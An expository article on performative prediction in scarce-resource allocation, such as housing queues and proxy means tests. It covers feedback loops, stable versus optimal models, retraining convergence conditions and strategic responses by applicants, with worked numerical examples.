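# AI planners whose recommendations change the behaviour of the populations they model

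## How an allocation system changes the people it models

Governments and aid agencies use predictive models to ration food aid, housing and cash benefits. Such a model uses records of earlier applicants to estimate something about each new applicant, such as how poor a household is or how long someone will stay homeless. The agency then uses the estimate to decide who gets priority. People respond to these decisions, so the next records come from a population that the model has already changed.

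Service providers in Los Angeles ask many homeless people to take a survey called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about housing history, disability and similar matters into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a score of 8 or more would give a person priority for permanent supportive housing, meaning an affordable home with case management attached. Far more people need homes than the county can house. A later revision of *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) reports that the county's inventory of June 2024 listed only about 28,600 permanent housing units, many of them already occupied. Los Angeles now uses the score to help decide who is eligible, but no longer to set the order of the queue. The loop is easiest to follow in a simpler arrangement, which *Who Pays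 the RENT?* (2025) describes as usual when resources are limited. In that arrangement, an agency ranks people by score and helps them from the top until the budget runs out.

Suppose a city's staff fit a model to past records to estimate each person's chance of still being homeless in two years. The city scores new applicants with the model and offers homes to the highest scorers until none remain. In response, some people move in and recover, some learn which answers affect their score, and some give up on the queue. The city's database fills with the answers and outcomes of people who lived under the scoring system. When staff retrain the model on those records and deploy it, people react again. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction whose use changes the data or the outcome that it predicts. Retraining is the usual remedy for data that have drifted,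 but Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the retrained model soon has the same problem. Sometimes the process settles on a model that retraining no longer changes, but that model need not be a good one.

The planner is the AI system together with the institution that uses it, whether the system decides who receives a scarce good or only recommends who should. The allocation rule maps what the planner has on record about a person to what that person receives.

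### Four channels

The good being allocated changes recipients' outcomes, which is generally the reason for providing it. When the Jamuna river flooded in Bangladesh in July 2020, a programme used upstream river levels to trigger electronic cash payments to households downstream a few days before the water reached them. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank volume by Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), reports that the payments cut a household's likelihood of going a whole day without food during the flood by 36 percent. An analyst who later used the records to find the households most at risk of hunger would see the recipients as fairly safe and might drop them from the programme. The same effect occurs in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that flag patients likely to be readmitted, which leads staff to arrange follow-up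 care that prevents the readmission. The effect can also run the other way. A bank that predicts default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

This channel has at least a partial fix. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank predict default at a given interest rate, and a housing planner could likewise predict each person's prospects with and without a home. A strict cut-off makes this difficult because nearly everyone above it gets a home and nearly everyone below it does not, so the records contain few similar people who differ only in whether they got one.

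Applicants change their answers or their behaviour. In randomly selected provinces of Indonesia, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to the census of 25 million households that it used to target aid. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) found in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* that, six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey but television sales had not changed, which suggests that households changed their answers rather than their purchases. The change in answers later faded, so the experiment shows that targeting can affect what people report, but not that the effect is large.

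Officials, as well as applicants, alter the records an allocation system uses. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) cites research by Camacho and Conover, among others, on local governments that let ineligible households into a welfare programme to gain votes. A caseworker who rephrases a survey question until a frightened client mentions a hospital stay would also be altering the record, but with better motives and perhaps a more accurate result.

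The rule also changes who applies. In Brazil, a household qualifies for income-tested benefits if its income falls below the threshold, whether its members work formally or informally. But many people believed that a formal job disqualified them, according to Grosh and colleagues, and the government ran campaigns to correct this belief. People who believe this have little reason to apply, so a planner that learns only from its applicants will have little data on poor people in formal jobs, and no way to detect the gap from that data.

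These four channels overlap with a classification by Pagan and colleagues that Fybish and Susnjak adopt. It lists six kinds of feedback loop, including loops through outcomes, through people who adapt to the model, and through which people the data cover. None of the six is specific to the official who fills in the form. That omission may be harmless for a bank or a video platform, but it leaves out a good part of the mechanism in welfare programmes, where an interviewer often records the household's information.

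### Proxy means tests, thresholds and errors

A means test measures an applicant's income, and sometimes assets, and checks them against administrative records. Grosh and colleagues note that a verified means test would make no mistakes if everyone eligible applied and the records were perfect. But the test depends on documented wages. Where most people earn informally, agencies commonly turn to a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as assets and family size. The formula gives only an estimate, so it misjudges some households even when they answer every question honestly.

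Georgia has used such a test for its main cash benefit since 2015. The payment falls in steps as the score rises, and the biggest drop comes at a score of 65,000, so two nearly identical households on either side of that threshold can receive quite different sums. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that the initial scores ran smoothly through the threshold, as one would expect if nobody were aiming for it. However, households could ask for a new assessment, and the share that did so jumped by 20 percentage points, from a base of 10, exactly at 65,000. The rate of reassessments started by the agency did not jump there. The final scores bunched just below the threshold, where the payment is higher.

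McConnell and Millán-Quijano call this manipulation, which is a little strong for a request that the rules allow. Households with wrongly high scores also have the most reason to complain when the error costs them money. Whether the requests were manipulation or corrections, the distribution of scores changed shape at a point set by the payment schedule, so anyone who refits the formula to the final scores will be fitting it partly to that schedule.

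Evaluators usually judge a test by counting two kinds of mistake: inclusion errors, which give help to someone outside the target group, and exclusion errors, which miss someone inside it. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* illustrates them with an economy of ten people. Four are poor, and closing their income gap would take $40, but the government has only $30, so administrators aim at the poorest two. If one of the two payments goes by mistake to the third-poorest person, the planner has made one error of each kind against the programme's own target. Against the poverty line, there is no inclusion error, because the third-poorest person is also poor, and two of the four poor people go without help whether or not the mistake is made. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which target it was measured against. The World Bank volume's main criticism of these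 measures is that a plain count treats confusing people at the 19th and 21st percentiles of welfare as just as bad as confusing people at the 5th and 60th.

Large errors can arise without any feedback. In 2012 two Romanian programmes applied 20 asset filters, each disqualifying between 1 and 9 percent of the households in the target income group. Together the filters excluded a third of the people the programmes were meant to help. Officials later recalibrated the filters on survey data, which was enough because the error came from the rule itself.

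Feedback makes targeting errors harder to count. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* asks whether an evaluator should record an inclusion error when a household receives a transfer, starts a small poultry business, and then has an income above the threshold while the payments continue. A survey taken then would show a household above the threshold receiving a benefit, and an auditor relying on that survey would rate the programme lower even though the transfer had helped raise the household's income.

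The effect on people's behaviour also depends on whether the planner's output is binding or advisory. In Georgia it is binding, and the score and the household's composition fix the monthly payment. Los Angeles has used scores as advice. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes a policy there that recommended supportive housing for people who scored 12 or higher, short-term rental help for those at 7 or below, and either one for those in between. Staff could not carry it out as written because there were too few places to meet the demand in each band, so somebody had to choose among people whom the policy treated alike. Caseworkers and officials have discretion to the extent that they can depart from a score or shape what goes into it. When the output is binding, they can still shape the data but cannot depart from the score, so one would expect more of the pressure to fall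 on the data.

### Morgenstern, Goodhart and Lucas

Economists were arguing about this problem long before anyone trained a model on welfare records. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reason was that a forecast published with authority causes activity that changes the outcome. For example, a prediction of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it, which makes the prediction false. A site that predicts you will like a video and so displays it prominently helps make the prediction true.

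In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose that when a traffic service predicts that a fraction p of a road's capacity will be in use, the fraction actually in use is 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.8 is wrong because it produces 0.5, but a forecast of 0.6 produces 0.6. At least one such self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can find valid predictions efficiently, even when the response is discontinuous. The same paper shows that these predictions can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation between people, in which case they would be little help to a planner that has to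 tell applicants apart.

The British economist Charles Goodhart came to the problem through monetary policy. His early work with Andrew Crockett had suggested a fairly stable relationship between the money supply and movements in output and prices, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and had an unhappy experience with it. Goodhart drew a lesson from this in *Problems of monetary management* (1975) that is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states it as the claim that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Indonesian televisions fit this well, since owning one is some indication of wealth until aid depends on it. Performative prediction is broader, though. Kehrenberg and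 colleagues observe that drivers who crowd a recommended road are not manipulating any measure. The same is true of a family that eats because the cash arrived.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gives the most exact version of the argument. The equations of an economic model summarise decisions that people made under the policies of their day. When policy changes, people choose differently, so the equations change too. A model may therefore forecast the next few quarters very well and still be useless for comparing one policy with another. Likewise, a welfare formula's accuracy on last year's applicants is no evidence of how well it will do once payments depend on it. A more elaborate model of change over time does not solve the problem by itself. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic,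 and that the difficulty was learning their parameters once policy disturbed the evidence.

Lucas allowed that if a government announces a rule and people understand it, their response may settle into a pattern that an analyst can estimate. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, no such estimate is possible. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". This advice is hard to apply to welfare, because applicants can also use a published scoring formula to work out which answers would help them qualify.

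### What scarcity adds

Rationing, unlike the arguments above, depends on a fixed budget. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) work out the consequences of a rule that serves groups in order of rank and shares whatever remains equally within the group where the budget runs out. Suppose a city has 100 homes, with 80 applicants in the top group and 40 in the next. The top 80 are certain of a home, which leaves 20 homes for the other 40, who each have a 50 percent chance. If one more person joins the top group, 19 homes remain and each of the 40 has a 47.5 percent chance. Each extra person in a higher group lowers the chance of everyone in the group where the budget runs out by one divided by that group's size. The top group loses nothing when the group below it grows.

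If one of the 40 gets a higher score and moves up, that person's chance of a home rises from 50 percent to certainty. The other 39 then compete for 19 homes, and their expected losses add up to the half a home that the mover gained. This is true whether the higher score comes from a lie, a caseworker's kindness or a real decline in health.

If all 40 find out how to move up, 120 people in one group will share 100 homes, and each will have an 83 percent chance of getting one. This raises the chances of the 40 and lowers those of the 80 whom the city had ranked as most in need. The score also no longer distinguishes the two groups, and the city will retrain the system on these records.

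Moon and Guha also analyse an alternative that gives each group a fixed share of the budget. One group can then grow without taking money from another, as long as the shares don't change and no leftovers move between groups, though members of the same group still compete. Fixed shares limit the damage from a surge of high scores to the group where it happens, but they also send some homes to people whom a strict ranking would have put lower.

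These effects matter more when the budget is tight. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* explains that if a programme can afford to serve all the poor, a payment to a better-off household wastes money but need not displace anyone, whereas in a rationed programme it takes the place of a payment to a poor household. Many programmes are severely rationed. The volume cites figures showing that 34 percent of Ethiopians were poor while social assistance covered 8 percent of the population, and that in Madagascar the poor outnumbered the people served by more than twenty to one. At those ratios, most poor households would go without help even if the score were perfect, and each has a reason to care how the score works.

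## The mathematics of predictions that alter their own data

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed source, so a model fitted to last year's applicants will meet the same kind of applicant next year. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the data depend on which model is deployed, which suits a rationed programme better. The model's parameters, such as the weights in a housing score, are written θ. The distribution map, D(θ), is the function from these parameters to the population data that result from deploying the model. For example, many applicants might report a hospital stay under one set of weights and few under another.

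Analysts compare models using a loss function, which penalises each prediction according to how wrong it was. The performative risk of a model, PR(θ), is its average loss on data drawn from D(θ). The model affects this loss both by making the predictions and by shaping the data they are checked against. Retraining, or repeated risk minimisation, accounts for only the first effect. In each round, staff collect data produced under the current model, treat those data as fixed, and pick the model with the lowest average loss on them.

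A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce. Staff can test for stability by refitting the model to their existing records and seeing whether it changes, but this does not test for optimality because they have no records from the models they never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

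### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a housing version, staff want to predict which applicants will have a home in two years, and the applicants fall into two equally large groups, marked x = 1 and x = −1. The model gives each person a probability of 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ sets the difference between the groups that exists without a forecast and ε sets the strength of the forecast's influence. Both are 0.2 in this example, so without a forecast 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would have homes. A positive ε makes forecasts self-fulfilling, as would happen if landlords preferred tenants with good scores.

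Ordinary learning on the old records gives θ = 0.2, which is correct for a population that nobody has yet scored. Once the city deploys this model, the true rates move to 74 and 26 percent, so the next two fits give 0.24 and 0.248. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predictions match the outcomes. The average squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

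| Model | θ | Predicted rates | Actual rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its predictions for both groups are wrong. When an event has probability p, even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes their outcomes further apart and cuts this unavoidable error from 0.1875 to 0.179. The exaggeration adds only 0.004 to the error.

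Under every model in the table, half of all applicants have a home. The optimal model widens the gap between the groups from 50 points under the stable model to 53. A planner designed to prioritise the worse-off group would do better to give everyone the same forecast, which leaves the gap at 40 points but has an error of 0.25.

### The incentive to make people predictable

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of switching models into two parts, learning and steering. Learning is the change in error on the existing data. Steering is the further change in error that occurs when the population responds to the new model and the data shift. Suppose the city switches from the stable model to the optimal one. On the records that the stable model produced, the new model's error is 0.194, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, so an analyst who tested it on those records would reject it.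 Once people have responded to the new model, steering lowers its error by 0.011.

Most aid programmes work in the opposite direction from the coin, because a bad forecast brings help. Setting ε to −0.2 models a planner that shifts resources towards the group with the worse forecast. The stable model then has θ = 0.167, and help narrows the gap between the groups, moving their rates from 70 and 30 percent to 66.7 and 33.3. The optimal model has θ = 0.143. It overstates the prospects of the worse-off group, so that group gets less help and the rates become 67.1 and 32.9 percent. The differences are tiny with these numbers, but it is uncomfortable that minimising error means holding back some of the help that would have made outcomes harder to forecast.

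Ordinary retraining does not act on this incentive, since it treats the data as fixed. But an agency that tried several models and kept the one with the lowest error in use would be partly selecting for models that steer people, whether or not anyone intended it. This problem comes from using accuracy as the goal. The loss function can instead reward a good outcome directly, as Perdomo notes in the 2025 paper on predictability. That removes the reward for predictability but does not settle whether the planner should steer people at all.

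### When retraining settles

The coin settles because the forecast influences it only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

- The loss is smooth. A small change in the data, or in the model, changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
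- The distribution map has limited sensitivity. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most L times that amount, and L is smaller than γ/β. The distance between two sets of data here is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other.

The proof follows a small difference between two deployed models through one round of retraining. Limited sensitivity keeps the resulting difference in the data to at most L times the difference between the models. By smoothness, the slope of the loss then changes by at most β times the difference in the data. By strong convexity, this moves the minimum of the loss by at most 1/γ times the change in slope. After one round, the difference between the models is therefore at most Lβ/γ times its original size. If that ratio is below one, the difference shrinks toward zero with repeated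 retraining. In the coin example, the corresponding ratio is 0.2, and the distance to the stable model shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Retraining can fail if any one condition is missing. Without strong convexity, the loss may have no curvature, and then slight feedback is enough to send the model from one extreme to the other. Perdomo and colleagues use a loss proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that is a small positive multiple of θ. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is positive and the best refit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit is 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two. The model at zero is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can change the slope of the loss abruptly, and the refitted model may again move too far. If the population is too sensitive to the model,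 it changes faster than retraining can correct. For example, if the outcome is a quantity such as income and ε is 1.5, the coin's formula gives successive models of 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and the values keep growing without limit.

These conditions are demanding even without considering how people behave. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that the two most common losses, squared error and log loss, are not strongly convex on each individual record. Adding a penalty on large weights fixes that. Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply with the data, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one. That distance grows in proportion to L, so the result is reassuring mainly for planners whose influence is weak.

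*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for strong influence. It assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a multiple of the model's own prediction. A large enough penalty on the size of predictions then makes retraining converge, however strong the feedback is. With ε = 1.5 and a penalty of 2, each new θ is (0.2 + 1.5θ)/3, and the sequence settles at 0.133 instead of diverging. This is a poor forecast, since the outcome it produces is 0.4, three times as large. But the prediction is proportional to the signal, so it still ranks people correctly, which may be enough for a planner that only ranks applicants.

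The order stays the same only if feedback affects everyone equally. Suppose two applicants face the same penalty, but one has a signal of 0.5 and no feedback, while the other has a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 1.5. Their predictions settle at 0.167 and 0.267, so the applicant with the weaker signal ranks higher. Unequal feedback seems likely in welfare, where an interview or a home visit may change one family's prospects greatly and another's hardly at all.

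### What fails at a hard threshold

Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example of a population with no stable model, which can be illustrated with a benefit office. The office models a single type of household, and θ is the household's predicted chance of going hungry. The office pays if θ is at least one half, and the payment always prevents hunger. If the office predicts 0, it pays nothing and the household goes hungry. Staff then refit the model and predict 1, so the office pays and the household eats, and the next refit predicts 0 again. No prediction is stable, because every value below one half leads to hunger and every other value prevents it.

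A prediction of one half minimizes the squared error, at 0.25. The household would be fed just as well with a prediction of 1, but the error would be 1, the same as with a prediction of 0, which leaves the household hungry.

The limited sensitivity condition fails here because an arbitrarily small change in θ at the cut-off reverses the outcome. Farina and Perdomo say that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act by applying a threshold to a prediction. This is true for an individual, whose prospects change abruptly at the cut-off, but not for every population.

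If scores are spread smoothly across many households, a small change in the weights moves only a few of them across the cut-off, so the data change only a little. The sensitivity L is then finite, though it can be large where many households score close to the cut-off, as they do just below 65,000 in Georgia. With whole-number scores such as the VI-SPDAT's, the data jump, because moving the cut-off from 8 to 9 changes the treatment of everyone who scored 8.

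The other two conditions, smoothness and strong convexity, depend on what the planner minimises. If staff fit the model by minimising a smooth, penalised loss and apply the cut-off afterwards, both still hold. If they choose the model with the fewest inclusion and exclusion errors, the loss is itself a step function and both fail as well.

Rationing can violate a more basic assumption, that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. In a ranked queue, the effective cut-off depends on the budget and on who else applied, so the same model can produce different data from one year to the next.

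### Calibrated predictions that say nothing

Perdomo's 2025 result requires calibration instead of the sensitivity condition. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the people it gives a 70 percent chance of an outcome go on to have that outcome. Perdomo's stricter version also requires this within many subgroups. One suitable method chooses each prediction at the point where its past errors on similar people and similar predictions balance. After many rounds, the forecaster makes a prediction for each new person using one of its past rules, picked at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

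Perdomo shows how uninformative calibrated forecasts can be, using a case with no information about individuals. If the forecast p is one half or less, the true probability is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the true probability is p − 0.01. Any single forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore off by 0.01. But if a forecaster picks 0.5 or 0.501 with equal probability, the average forecast and the average rate of the outcome are both 0.5005. These forecasts are very nearly calibrated, but they are almost the same for everyone, so they explain none of the variance in who has the outcome. Their mean squared error is about 0.25, close to the highest any forecast could produce in this case.

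A forecast of 0 would make the probability of the outcome 0.01, and a forecast of 1 would make it 0.99, so each would have an error of only 0.01. These are the two most accurate forecasts. If the outcome is having a home, 1 percent of people would have one under the first forecast and 99 percent under the second, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer the second.

Perdomo's theorem also covers less than a welfare agency would need. It assumes that forecasts change outcomes but do not change the recorded features, so it does not cover applicants who change their answers. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that the second assumption fails in schools when resources are finite, because helping one student may leave less help for another. The same is true of any housing queue.

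### Stability for any population

Farina and Perdomo removed both restrictions in February 2026 with a result about online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model after each new piece of data. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is one example.

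By the theorem, if a planner deploys the successive models of a no-regret algorithm and then draws at random from all of them, the resulting mixture is approximately stable. The approximation error is, on average, the regret per round. The theorem holds however people respond, because no-regret algorithms come with guarantees against an adversary who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data. A population that reacts to the model cannot produce worse data than that adversary.

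The benefit office illustrates this kind of stability. Suppose its staff refit the model to all the records so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the predictions run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and approach one half. Half of them fall just short of the cut-off, so the household gets its payment in about half the rounds. No fixed prediction would have had a noticeably lower error on the records this process generated, and in that sense the office has no reason to retrain. But the household still goes hungry about half the time, whereas a fixed prediction of exactly one half would have about the same error and would feed it every time.

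The theorem guarantees that a lottery over models is stable on average, but not that it is optimal. Farina and Perdomo note this limit and cite worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk. The guarantee also requires people to respond to the prediction that the randomly chosen model makes about them, as students do in the paper's school example. Applicants for aid often have to decide what to report before they know which model will score them. They would then be responding to the lottery itself, and the guarantee does not carry over directly to that case.

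The number of deployments required is a further obstacle. For losses that are convex but not strongly so, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of deployments, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 of them. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs far fewer. The number is roughly proportional to d log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the acceptable error, and they prove that for small errors no method can do much better in the worst case. For a formula with 20 weights and an error of 0.01, that is about 90 deployments, leaving constants aside. A social media platform might manage this in a few years, but an agency that revises its formula once a year would need about 90 years.

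The same paper shows when a planner can use a single model instead of randomising over several. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and Lβ/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. When the ratio is clearly above one, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The planner therefore needs to randomise to have a guarantee that covers strongly reactive populations.

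### Populations that remember

The basic framework assumes that people respond fully to each new model and forget the previous one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it does not specify how long the response takes. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank rewards.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next population depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model. It gives conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium, and shows that retraining ends near an optimal model. The framework also covers groups that acquire information and resources at different rates. If families with an adviser learn a new formula in its first year and others learn it in the third, the records at any moment mix responses to several formulas.

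A planner that tries to measure feedback can get badly misleading results when people respond slowly. Hardt shows that if people respond fully each round, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, ε. In the coin example, the model moves from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248. The second change is one-fifth of the first, so ε is 0.2, and staff can then calculate the stable model without further retraining.

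Suppose that in each round only half the population adopts the behaviour the new model induces, while the rest stay as they were. The models become 0.2, 0.22 and 0.232, still approaching 0.25. The second change is now 0.6 times the first, so staff who used Hardt's formula would conclude that ε is 0.6 and μ is 0.1. These wrong numbers happen to give the right stable model, since 0.1/(1 − 0.6) is 0.25. But they imply that more extreme forecasts always reduce error, so staff looking for the optimum would choose forecasts of 0 and 1. The true long-run error of those forecasts is 0.2, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875.

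Farina and Perdomo extend their February theorem to populations that respond in any way to the whole history of models. The theorem then guarantees only that, on average, no single fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose. A different model, used from the start, might have led to quite different data, which the theorem does not cover.

### How much the planner knows about the response

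The information a planner has about D determines which of these methods it can use. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort the possibilities into four levels. The examples here apply these levels to a benefit programme.

| Level | What the planner has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Data from real deployments only | Records from the few formulas an agency has used |
| 1b | A simulator that it can run freely but cannot look inside | A simulated town whose households react to any formula |
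| 2a | A model of how each record changes, plus records from before the change | A census, plus an equation for which assets households stop reporting |
| 2b | A full probability model of the data under any formula | Equations for both the households and their reactions |

At level 1a, every experiment is a policy that real people live under, and each round may take years. At level 1b, retraining takes little effort, and staff can repeat it until the model stops changing. At levels 2a and 2b, the planner can search for the optimal model directly because it can calculate what each candidate would do to the data. The result is only as good as the assumed population response, which staff have to estimate from data.

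Agencies that have deployed only a few formulas are at level 1a, while much of the research is at the higher levels. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Building one would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models tried. Researchers usually add an invented response to an ordinary dataset. Perdomo and colleagues did this in 2020 with credit records. They assumed that applicants change features, such as their number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the lender gives each one, and that their risk of default stays the same. Real applicants may respond more weakly, or in ways that change their risk of default.

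## How applicants respond to a scoring rule

The standard model of how applicants respond to a rule is strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set it up as a game in which a planner first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded features. Each person sees the rule and can then change those features at a cost. Someone the rule would reject makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, provided the gain from acceptance exceeds that cost. Someone the rule would already accept changes nothing.

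Suppose a programme gives $200 to households that own at most two of ten listed assets. A household with three will hide or sell one if that costs it less than $200. A household with six would have to hide or sell four, and probably won't. The model therefore predicts that most changes come from households close to the threshold, which fits the bunching of final scores in Georgia.

If everyone faces the same costs and the planner knows them, the planner can largely undo the effect. For example, if every applicant can add two points, it raises the cut-off by two. Hardt and colleagues proved that a planner can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can find even a locally optimal rule in the general case.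 For welfare programmes, the bigger difficulty is that applicants face different costs and rarely know the rule. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, notes that most research assumes people fully know the rule and that they seldom do.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming, meaning that it alters the recorded feature but not the underlying condition. Their example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books at home, which is correlated with success at school. Parents could respond by filling an attic with unread books. Unlike a family that hides its television from a surveyor, they would really have changed what they own, but the books would do nothing for the child's education. England and Scotland caused this kind of waste on a large scale when they taxed windows as a visible sign of wealth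 and owners boarded them up.

Other responses are improvements. A student who studies harder to win a place may learn more. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) measures improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average outcome if they had not responded. The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive.

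Past records may not show which kind of response a rule will produce. Miller and colleagues consider a software company that scores job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Its records show that people who contribute more are better engineers. If contributing builds skill, rewarding it will produce better engineers. If skilled people simply like to contribute, the reward will produce more contributions but not better engineers. The correlation could be the same in both cases. Similarly, a cash benefit that requires children to attend school improves learning only if attendance causes learning.

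Miller and colleagues proved that any general method for finding scoring rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover which features cause the outcome. For example, if applicants can change only one feature, a rule can improve the outcome only if that feature affects it. Anyone who can tell whether such a rule exists can therefore tell whether the feature affects the outcome.

The effect of a scoring rule depends on what applicants find easy to change as well as on which features affect the outcome, so it isn't enough to remove features that have no effect. A test score does not cause learning, but a school that rewards test scores will encourage learning if students find it easier to study than to cheat.

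A planner can get some of this causal knowledge from how applicants respond. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the planner does not know at first which features matter, and learns this by observing what happens when people change them. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a related approach that uses published rules as natural experiments, and notes that both methods apply only to predicting a quantity, not to yes-or-no decisions.

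These ideas come mostly from lending, hiring and admissions, where a better score means a better-qualified person. In aid programmes, a higher priority usually means greater need, so people who change their actual condition to qualify have to become worse off. The charity GiveDirectly originally chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof. A family that put off buying a metal roof to qualify would be neither lying nor improving its life. Auditors checking the programme's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the family would in fact have a thatched roof.

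### Five applicants and three homes

The basic model leaves out rationing, under which a higher score for one applicant lowers the chances of others. Suppose a city has three homes and five applicants, whose needs are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. If everyone answers honestly, the three applicants with the greatest need get homes, and the total need served is 27.

Now suppose that only the applicants with needs of 7 and 6 can add five points to their scores, perhaps because they have an adviser who knows the survey. They score 12 and 11 and take two of the homes. The applicants with needs of 9 and 8 lose theirs, and the total need served falls to 23. The city would do better to draw three names at random, which would serve 24 on average. The damage depends on who can raise their scores. If the applicants with needs of 10 and 9 had the adviser instead, the original three would still get the homes.

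If all five add five points, the ranking stays the same and their effort gains them nothing. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) proves a general version of this result for college admissions. When effort is equally burdensome for all applicants, competition leaves their ranks unchanged. In equilibrium, though, applicants who cannot win a place make no extra effort, and those who can make just enough to avoid being overtaken.

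For example, suppose each applicant values a home as much as five points of effort. The applicant with a need of 7 would raise their score as high as 12 to get a home, so the top three are safe only if they reach 12 as well. They have to add 2, 3 and 4 points, and the person closest to losing a home adds the most. A college may value the extra studying, but in a housing queue the nine points of effort are wasted. The effort also distorts the records, since the average score of the people housed rises from 9 to 12 although their needs have not changed.

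Liu and colleagues found that some randomness reduces this pressure. If the city gives each of the top four scorers a three-in-four chance of a home, crossing the cut-off is worth less. By the same reasoning, the effort needed to stay safe falls from 9 points to 5.25. But expected need served also falls, from 27 to 25.5.

Liu and colleagues also studied two groups with equal ability, one of which gets a higher score for the same effort. The disadvantaged group wins fewer places, and its members who win places have to work harder than equally able members of the other group.

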